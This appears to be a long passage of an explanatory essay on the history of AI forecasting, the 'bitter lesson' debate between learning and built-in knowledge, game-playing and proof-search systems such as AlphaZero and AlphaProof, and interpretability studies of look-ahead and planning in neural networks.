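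Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting human-level machines. But people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine does accounts 100 times as fast as a person but operates a digger only twice as fast. If machines are scarce, a company gains more by using them for accounts and hiring people to operate the diggers. The passage therefore qualifies Simon's predictions about employment, but not his predictions about machines' abilities.

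Other sentences from 1960 support the stronger reading. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, quotes Simon as expecting machines that could replace "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. Simon added that more people would work as "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (mahouts drive elephants) and fewer as scientists and executives.

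The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the most precise dates. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. His guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he thought likely. He also expected such a machine to design better machines, leading to an "explosion" of progress. His later forecasts appear below with those of Simon and Minsky.

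| Forecast | What it predicted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any work that people can do | 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines that can tackle the most difficult problems of science | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | Probably, a machine far better than any person at all intellectual activities | By 2000 |
| Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
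| Good, 1970 | The machine described in 1965 | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good pushed his best guess back by 16 years. Minsky had been more cautious in 1961, when he said machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence within his lifetime. He was 33 then and died in 2016.

These forecasts were badly wrong. The strongest AI systems of 2026 do a great deal of intellectual work, but 46 years after Simon's date they still can't do every job a person can.

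Some early forecasts were much more cautious. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group that did not expect machines alone to do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider thought this might leave 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

### The quotation in Life

The most extreme forecast is probably not genuine. It appeared in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about SRI's robot Shakey. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, and that its powers would be "incalculable" a few months after that. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little optimistic, and that many suggested 15 years.

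Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal, according to histories that Muehlhauser cites. Bertram Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project, said the article contained many quotations that were imaginary or out of context. He also said that nobody had demonstrated the robot for Darrach, because the laboratory was changing computers. Darrach nevertheless described following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour.

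The article also misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrongly claims that Shakey could explore the moon for months with the right equipment. Darrach expected the chess program Mac Hack to beat the masters in four or five years, but no computer beat a grandmaster in a tournament until 1988.

Minsky later said that he had agreed with McCarthy's estimate of four to 400 years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range dates from 1981, which makes it weak evidence of what he thought in 1970. McCarthy was giving a range of five to 500 years by 1972. Anyone who wants to show that early researchers were overconfident can instead cite Minsky's real forecast of 1967, which was optimistic enough.

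### What 63 scientists expected in 1972

Donald Michie, one of Lighthill's critics, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) wrote that there was no objective basis for forecasting progress and that he could only record opinions. One question asked how many years it would take to build a computer system with adult human-level intelligence. The post *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, lists the number of answers.

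| Years | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

The answers add up to 63, so four of the 67 scientists apparently didn't answer this question, which explains why some accounts give 67 respondents and others 63. Muehlhauser reports the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years and 42% for more than 50. The last figure should be 41% if the counts are right.

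The options were so coarse that someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this was longer than the typical estimate in almost all later surveys. Of the 63 scientists, the 17 who chose 20 years or less were wrong, but the other 46 gave answers that nobody could have proved wrong before 2022.

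*The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) uses archives to trace the questionnaire's origin. In June 1972 Michie gave it to a small group of researchers at a conference on Lake Como, on the first day and again on the last, and later sent it to the larger group. Most of the 63 answers were not especially optimistic, though Powell presents this kind of forecasting as typical of an overoptimistic AI establishment. That description may fit some of the establishment's leaders.

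Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) were similarly cautious, writing in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* that machines were "still remote" from intelligence comparable to human thought. Neither source shows what most researchers believed in 1957 or 1967. By 1972 researchers had seen several forecasts begin to fail, which may have made some of them more cautious.

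### Patterns in 95 forecasts

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed a larger set of predictions about AI, made from 1950 to 2012. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, had collected the 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, leaving out predictions beyond 2100. More than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed all showed this pattern. Armstrong and colleagues found no sign that forecasters, as some people had suspected, chose dates just early enough for AI to save them from death.

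They also explained why expertise might not help. Earlier research had found that experts judge best when they perform similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts that general AI will arrive in 20 years has to wait 20 years to check the prediction, and then has only one result to learn from.

Muehlhauser doubted that these forecasts were representative. In a related collection of 65 forecasts by individuals, 46 came from just three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 by people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. MIRI's co-founder belonged to the circle of futurists, and MIRI created the website that published most of the interviews, so its contractors may have collected the forecasts that were easiest for them to find. Only three of the 65 were made between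 1971 and 1992, too few to support the joke that AI has always been 20 years away.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a statistical problem with an inference by Armstrong and Sotala. They had noticed that failed forecasts looked much like the whole collection, and inferred that newer forecasts were probably flawed in similar ways. Suppose forecasters in 1980, 1990 and 2000 were always evenly split between predicting AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2005, the 10-year and 20-year forecasts from 1980 would have failed, along with the 10-year forecasts from 1990. Two-thirds of the failures would be 10-year forecasts, although these made up a third of the total. Failed forecasts should therefore look shorter than the rest even when forecasters never change their habits. If they don't, older and newer forecasts probably differed.

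Forecasts from before and after 2000 were similar, but all six from before 1980 were shorter than the collection's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64. The earliest public forecasts seem, then, to have been unusually optimistic.

### Early success and chess

Simon said in the speech that he based his four optimistic predictions on programs that already worked and on how fast research was moving. Minsky similarly began his 1967 forecast with machines that could play games, learn and handle simple language.

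Armstrong and colleagues see the same reasoning behind the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave AI its name. Its organisers expected ten people to make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, including language and the formation of concepts. They were well qualified to judge, since one had designed the IBM 701 computer and another, Claude Shannon, had founded information theory. They were used to making a simple model of a complicated problem and improving it until it was useful, and in 1955 they had little reason to think language would be different.

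The forecasters' own accounts are good evidence that they went wrong by assuming that methods which worked on small problems would also work on large ones, where the combinatorial explosion usually made them fail. Some people learned this only gradually. The computer designer Danny Hillis recalled that AI at MIT was in "explosive growth" when he arrived as a student in 1974, but a few years later he found that the methods didn't seem to work on larger problems.

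Chess made early success look more important than it was. The Computer History Museum traces this to a long philosophical tradition that treated logic and problem solving as the essence of intelligence. Simon said that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) cites this from a 1973 article, but a slide in Ensmenger's 2011 talk *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* dates it to 1958. The earlier date would put the belief close to the 1957 forecasts.

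AI researchers hoped chess would be as convenient a subject for them as Drosophila, the fruit fly used to study heredity, was for geneticists. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and players already had rating systems and centuries of recorded games. In 1950 Shannon described two ways to program a computer to play it. In the first, the program examines every line of play to a certain depth, scores the final positions, and works backwards on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. In the second, it explores only the promising moves, as people do. Shannon preferred the second approach and expected the first to play slowly and badly.

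The brute-force approach won because it was easy to program and benefited directly from faster computers. By the early 1970s, researchers had almost abandoned the selective approach. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second with 480 specialised chips, but could only play chess. McCarthy compared this to geneticists spending their time breeding racing flies, which would have given them mainly "very fast fruit flies" and some science.

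Ensmenger shows that AI researchers treated chess as a measure of intelligence, and Deep Blue's victory showed that they were mistaken. But much of the study is about later tournaments, so it explains why people kept working on chess better than it explains the dates Simon and Minsky chose for their forecasts.

### Every man is a Grandmaster

Another explanation is *Moravec's paradox*, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, which holds that abstract reasoning takes little computation while perception and movement take an enormous amount. People find long division hard and walking through a crowded room easy, but early computers were good at the first and very bad at the second. Anyone who judges a task's difficulty by how hard people find it will therefore expect a machine that proves theorems to master everyday tasks soon afterwards.

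Michie wrote in 1973 that there are no human amateurs at finding one's way around or assembling objects by hand, because "every man is a Grandmaster at these tasks" after a lifetime of practice. Since people don't notice the skill involved, they assume these tasks are simple.

Michie gave the example of a computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon and back. A few equations described everything in its world that mattered. He thought a trip to the tobacconist's was much harder. The stairs might be blocked, the front door might be locked, or it might be raining, and nobody could write a routine for every combination.

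Armstrong and colleagues list this mistake among the reasons why the Dartmouth proposal seemed plausible, and later experience confirms that the tasks were harder than they looked. But the mistake can't explain all the optimism. Simon had already seen in 1960 that rough environments would favour people over machines. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, and that getting from there to the equivalent of a human baby would mostly be a matter of expense. He expected the seemingly primitive part to be hard and still predicted success by 1978.

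Some researchers also underestimated how much computing power they needed. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible but doubtful that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung phone from 2015 was 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

### Money and silence

AI researchers also had financial reasons to sound confident. Early AI had few commercial uses and needed expensive computers, so in Haigh's view the field depended on persuading a few wealthy sponsors that spectacular success was near. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune magazine in 1982 that when money had been hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

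Powell found that worries about funding affected how Michie presented AI. In 1971 Michie planned the Lake Como conference around threats such as unemployment and military danger. By the time it met, Lighthill's review had put Michie's funding at risk, and the programme had expanded to include AI's benefits. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one, and Michie still published a poll in which most respondents expected human-level AI to take decades.

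The evidence that sponsors influenced forecasts is weaker for the most famous ones. Simon made his to a professional society, not to a sponsor. In the 1960s, ARPA (later DARPA) funded leading laboratories without formal competitive review or a commitment to specific results, so the laboratories had less need to promise a date. Sponsors may have rewarded optimism, but nobody has shown that Simon, Good or Minsky predicted something they didn't believe.

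The surviving forecasts may also give a distorted picture of what researchers thought. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers contain no estimate of when general AI would arrive. Researchers who expected it soon had more reason to write about it than those who didn't.

Shannon is the clearest example of a less optimistic founder. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, but he thought machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961 he suggested that tasks such as translation might need a new kind of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single part had a simple job.

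John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was not a computer expert, took part in the same 1961 discussion. McCarthy told him that his picture of computers was out of date, and Minsky offered bets on what machines would eventually do. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

The 1972 poll supports the idea that optimists spoke up more, since its middle answer was much later than any of the six public forecasts from before 1980. But most of those forecasts were several years older than the poll, so part of the difference may come from researchers changing their minds. Muehlhauser found no other AI scientist from the period who had published a pessimistic forecast.

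### Was there a first AI winter?

Popular histories often say that the failed promises led to an "AI winter" from about 1974 to 1980, before the better-known one that followed the expert systems boom. In this account, Lighthill's report ended most British funding and American sponsors became less generous.

Haigh argues that the field grew during the 1970s. In 1973 the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books throughout the decade.

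These numbers show that interest in AI didn't collapse, but they don't measure research funding. Someone could join the ACM's group without having a job in AI, and a book could mention AI to criticise it. Haigh accepts that a few leading laboratories may have suffered. In 1973 Congress barred ARPA from supporting research with no direct military purpose, and the people most affected were also the most likely to write memoirs.

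Histories that focus on funding also differ. Some authors date the setbacks from 1966, when a critical report led the US government to cancel its support for machine translation. But Nils Nilsson called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and wrote that promising applications had kept overall funding up. This evidence is consistent with a severe AI winter in Britain and at some American laboratories, but not with a worldwide decline in the field.

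Confidence in general AI did fall, though. Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how difficult it would be. The 1980s boom was mainly about narrow expert systems. The historical record therefore contains one major wave of failed forecasts about general AI, from about 1956 to 1973, rather than a regular cycle.

### Lessons for forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

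Some writers treat this history as a warning about later forecasts. Conversable Economist argued in 2020 that the optimism of 1957 doesn't prove later optimism wrong, but does suggest that even the most expert and imaginative people can be too excited to see the difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues recommend much wider margins of error for forecasts. They concluded that the Dartmouth organisers should have been far more reliable than Dreyfus by any reasonable standard, yet the organisers were wrong and Dreyfus was right, so impressive credentials are a poor reason to trust a predicted date.

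The researchers at Lake Como concentrated on a distant future with human-level machines and put off acting on the risks they had identified. Powell warns of a similar pattern among researchers today who use surveys about future AI to justify a focus on extreme outcomes, while neglecting harms that could come sooner.

AI Impacts points out that a reasonable person could always forecast general AI in "about 20 years", although a common argument is that such forecasters must be ignoring the evidence. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of general AI each year would put the chance of reaching it within 23 years at about 50%. If a year passes without success and nothing else changes, their estimate is still 23 years.

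There are also good reasons to doubt the analogy with the 1950s. Simon extrapolated from a handful of programs, each built for one kind of task. By 2025 a single AI system could write software, solve mathematical problems and discuss almost any subject, without anyone defining a new problem space for each request. Forecasters could also test predictions about the next model within months, which gave them some of the feedback that earlier experts lacked. The failure of one wave of forecasts, based on different methods, is therefore weak evidence against forecasts based on these newer results.

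Scepticism has a mixed record too. Conversable Economist wrote in 2020 that AI was "a considerable distance" from handling the full range of human problems. That distance shrank quickly over the next six years. Shannon had warned in 1963 that technological forecasts are more often too conservative, because people expect steady progress when growth is exponential. Someone who rejected every early forecast would have been right about the dates, but would not have learned when to start taking such forecasts seriously.

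Armstrong and colleagues distinguish forecasts that depend on "grind", or progress through effort and resources, from those that depend on "insight", which requires new ideas. People can often predict grind fairly well, as they did with the steady improvement of computer chips, but have no good way to predict when someone will have an idea. McCarthy thought in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. A forecaster in 2026 who gives a narrow range of dates for full human-level AI needs evidence that the necessary new ideas have already been found.

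## Does general ability come from knowledge, or from learning and computing power?

The knowledge principle, which guided expert systems and Cyc, was half right. The general AI systems of 2026 contain an enormous amount of knowledge, but they got most of it through training, not from rules people wrote. Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. Board games are a good place to compare their views, because programmers have tried nearly every approach on them and it is easy to see which program wins.

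### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power beat methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power will stay the same. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it less than triples during a three-year project, so building in knowledge looks like the best way to get ahead. Over 20 years it grows about a thousandfold, and a program designed around its developers' knowledge often can't make good use of the increase. Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that can.

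Besides chess and Go, he cites speech recognition, where statistical models that did much more computation outperformed systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, trained networks similarly replaced hand-designed methods for finding edges and shapes.

Search alone doesn't fit Sutton's lesson very well. GPS and QA3 were general search programs with little built-in knowledge, and they would have failed because of the combinatorial explosion even on much faster computers. Sutton's case is much stronger for search combined with learning.

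### Brooks counts the human work

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that learning moves the human work elsewhere instead of removing it. People had designed the structure that let image-recognition networks of the time recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that learning this structure from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also chose the training method and labelled the images.

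Brooks also thought that networks performed worse because of what people had left out of them. One network classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He added that the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks.

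Later results support Sutton on the first point. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, a network with much less built-in knowledge about images than older networks. It did worse than comparable older networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on 300 million. The built-in knowledge helped only when data was scarce. Brooks was right that the largest models would be too expensive for most universities, although companies have kept paying for them.

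The two positions overlap more than their titles suggest. Sutton objects to building in knowledge about a subject, such as how to play chess, while Brooks counts all human ingenuity, including the design of the learning method. Some of that ingenuity clearly matters. In the Time Leap Challenge for SAT solvers, better algorithms improved performance over two decades at least as much as faster hardware did.

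### Checkers and chess

Arthur Samuel of IBM had combined search with learning by the 1950s. His checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up weighted features, such as the number of pieces on each side. To improve the weights, it compared a position's immediate score with the score it got by looking ahead. If a position scored 2 at first but 5 after looking ahead, the program adjusted the weights to bring the first score closer to the second, which was usually more reliable.

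In "Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers" (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it after eight or ten hours of play. But Samuel himself wrote the list of 38 features from which the program chose. Newell and Simon later found that few programs performed at an expert level, and named Samuel's program and DENDRAL among the best-known exceptions, although Samuel's program had lost all eight of its games in 1966 against the two contenders for the world title.

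In the same October 1975 lecture, Newell and Simon judged that playing good chess by brute force had become "a much less promising direction", because programs had searched very large trees with only modest results. They acknowledged that nothing in theory ruled it out. But in 1976, according to the Computer History Museum, a program called Chess 4.5 became the first to win a human chess tournament, helped by a more efficient search. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, by 3½ points to 2½.

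Sutton treats Deep Blue's success as a victory for search over knowledge. The Computer History Museum largely agrees. It says Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs from 20 years earlier and won mainly because its hardware was faster.

But Deep Blue also contained a lot of hand-written chess knowledge. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reported in *Deep Blue* (2002) that its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 features. An earlier version with about 6,400 had lost to Kasparov in 1996. Between the matches they roughly doubled the number of chess chips, added features and worked with grandmasters, so we can't tell from the second match how much each change contributed. Newell and Simon were wrong about what brute force could achieve in chess, but Deep Blue's success did not carry over to other tasks.

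### How AlphaZero chooses a move

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned what Deep Blue's designers had written by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a board position. It outputs a probability for each move, indicating how promising the move looks, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

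AlphaZero uses these outputs in a *Monte Carlo tree search*. Earlier programs of this type estimated a position's value by playing random games from it, hence the name, but AlphaZero uses the network's estimate instead. It repeats the following steps:

1. Start from the current position and follow moves through the tree, at each point choosing the move with the highest score.
2. On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, run the network on it and add it.
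3. Pass the network's value back along the path and update the average value of each move on it. The sign changes at every level, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. The score in step 1 is

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value found so far for the move, P is the network's probability for it, and n is how often the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c sets how much to explore. The second term favours moves that look promising but have had few tries. In this example, c is 1 and the search has made nine tries:

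| Move | Probability (P) | Tries (n) | Average value (Q) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

The search tries B next. Suppose it finds a strong reply from the opponent that makes the new position worth −0.3 to the player. B's average falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and its score falls to 0.34. A's score is now about 0.42, so the search returns to A. It spends little time on C, which is how it avoids most of the combinatorial explosion.

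AlphaZero started with random weights and trained by playing against itself, running 800 of these simulations for each move. After each game, training adjusted the network's values towards the final result and its probabilities towards the share of simulations each move had received. If the network had given a move 30% but the search spent 60% of its simulations on it, training raised the move's probability, so the next search started from a better guess.

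AlphaZero's training deals with a weakness that Newell and Simon described in their lecture. Chess programs generally used what they learned about a position only at that point in the search tree, so they had to work out the same facts again elsewhere. AlphaZero's training stores the results of search in weights that the network applies to every position.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four. This took an unusually large amount of computing power, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games and another 64 training the network.

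In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, with a minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

Critics complained that Stockfish had too little memory and a fixed time for each move. DeepMind gave it better conditions for the match in its longer report, published in *Science* in 2018, and AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

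Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did. Separately, they suggest that AlphaZero's search suits a neural network because it averages the values it finds, so the network's errors tend to cancel out, whereas alpha-beta search picks out the best and worst values and can carry the largest error up to the final decision.

### What people no longer had to supply

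Stockfish's programmers had written measures of pawn structure, king safety and mobility, and rules for deciding which moves to examine first. Stockfish also used a book of openings and tables of solved endgames. AlphaZero had none of these. Its network supplied the heuristic and, in its inner layers, a representation of the position that made good and bad moves easier to tell apart. People had always had to provide both the heuristic and the representation for GPS, A* and Samuel's program.

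People still gave AlphaZero the rules, which define the operators and the goal test, and a suitable way to encode the board and the moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the tree search was also built-in knowledge, since AlphaZero hadn't learned to search. This is a fair objection to the claim that AlphaZero started from nothing, but the same search worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), so the search was not knowledge of any one game.

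AlphaZero's method was much more general than the networks it produced. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well. No single AlphaZero network came close to meeting Newell and Simon's standard of acting appropriately in any real situation.

Stockfish later replaced its hand-written evaluation with a learned one, but remained competitive using a search algorithm that people had refined for decades. Its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions in 2020 and removed the last of the hand-written evaluation in 2024. They kept alpha-beta search, and Stockfish has since usually finished ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

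LLMs extend the same change beyond games. An LLM can start from a problem described in ordinary words and identify on its own which facts matter and what to try first.

### What training and search each contribute

Training a network to guide a search can make an otherwise infeasible search practical. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, with 100 options at each step and only one that works. Random choices succeed once in 10^40 attempts. If a network picks the right step 50% of the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 80%, it succeeds about once in 87, and 200 attempts have a 90% chance of including a correct proof. More attempts can therefore make up for the network's remaining mistakes. Real proofs allow more than one route, but training and extra attempts help in the same way.

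Experiments on games have measured how much learning and search each contribute. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had a rating of 5,185 with search. When it played the move its network rated most probable, without search, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which used search.

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs of many sizes to play Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. With ten times as much computation in training, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much search during play. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position. Jones used boards no larger than nine by nine, so the exact ratio may not apply elsewhere.

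For language models, whether computing is better spent on training or on answering depends on the difficulty of the problem. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues used school competition mathematics to compare extra computing at answer time with a larger model. On easy and medium problems, a small model with extra computing at answer time could beat a model about 14 times its size. On the hardest problems, more training was the better use of the computing, because the small model almost never succeeded and extra attempts didn't help much.

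### Longer answers instead of trees

OpenAI made answer-time computation a central feature of a product with its model o1 in September 2024. It used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. It scored 83% when its answer to each problem was the most common one from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o, an earlier model that answered without this reasoning, solved 12%.

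The chain of thought can include false starts and corrections, so it works partly like a search. But the model writes it as one continuous text, without a separate program that keeps a tree of alternatives.

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried adding such a tree, but its 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lists Monte Carlo tree search among its unsuccessful attempts. A chess position has about 35 possible moves, whereas a language model chooses each word fragment from more than 100,000. DeepSeek limited the number of branches, but this could trap the search among poor solutions. The company also found it hard to train a network to judge unfinished reasoning. Ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers worked better.

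### Searching for proofs

Formal mathematics suits tree search better, because a proof assistant such as Lean can check each step and reject any that doesn't follow. DeepMind's AlphaProof treats a proof in Lean much as AlphaZero treats a game. A position is the set of statements still to prove, and a move is a *tactic*, an instruction that simplifies a statement or splits it into parts. A network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and this estimate is much like the heuristic in A*.

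In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), Thomas Hubert, Rishi Mehta and colleagues explain that AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems, which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical text. For a very hard problem, it also generated many variations and continued to train on them before returning to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the contestants had.

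A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems in English and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose within the contestants' time limit. Neither needed a formal language or a proof checker, although people had to grade the answers.

Researchers have also concluded from this history that learned systems still need explicit reasoning tools. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that LLMs can't reliably plan or check their own plans, and should propose candidate plans for an external program to test. The 2025 olympiad results count against the strong version of this claim, as do the planning results of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched specialised planners without using tools. The case for external checkers is stronger where an error would be serious or a proof is too long for people to read.

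OpenAI used far more computing at answer time for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the result in 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for a century. The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof.

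The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI began using the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects how much of the discovery to credit to the agents' search and how much to a human idea, but it doesn't affect the proof.

| System | How it looks for a solution | Explicit tree search? |
|---|---|---|
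| AlphaZero | Tries moves in a tree of board positions | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Tries tactics in a tree of unfinished proofs | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Writes one long chain of reasoning | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Keeps and varies the best programs | No |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents | Many agents work on the problem | None reported |

All five generate candidates, so an explicit tree is only one way to use computing power at answer time.

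### Look-ahead inside a chess network

People wrote AlphaZero's tree search, but a network might also learn to look ahead by itself, within the single calculation that produces its answer. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela's network with the tree search switched off.

Leela's network processes the board in 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each square, so the researchers could look for information about particular moves. They started with 900,000 chess puzzles and removed those that a weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In each, they tested whether Leela's first move depended on information about the third move, which the same player makes after the opponent's reply.

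They first made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that altered the best move. They then copied the numbers for one square from the changed board into the calculation for the original. Doing this for the square where the third move would land had an effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an effect large enough to reduce it only from 50% to about 37%.

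The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Erasing a single number in it, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, was enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than 10% of the puzzles. They also trained a *probe*, a simple program that reads information from a network's internal numbers. It predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

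This is strong evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, because the first two experiments changed the network's choice. But Jenner and colleagues selected difficult positions that Leela solved, and they followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found weaker signs that the network looks ahead to the seventh move. In 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that it considers alternatives, which is closer to search.

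### Plans in Sokoban and in language models

Researchers found even clearer evidence in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, with no search program and no explicit model of the rules. Using probes, they could read the network's planned routes from its internal numbers. When the researchers made the network wait five turns before moving, the routes became more accurate.

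They then built levels with a short route and a long one and altered the network's internal plan to favour the long one. The network followed the altered plan for its own movements in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, and for a box's route in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of trials for the network's movements and 4% to 32% for a box's route. The plans seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. This resembles bidirectional search, a classical algorithm that nobody had programmed into the network.

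The evidence for language models is more mixed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". It found a representation of "rabbit" in the model before the second line began. Changing that representation altered both the final word and the words that led up to it. Anthropic's researchers had expected the model to write the line word by word without much forethought.

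*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for similar planning in open models with up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers had the models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows. Only the largest model reliably got "an" right. When they steered the larger models towards a new rhyme in a couplet, the models produced it about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not lead up to it any better.

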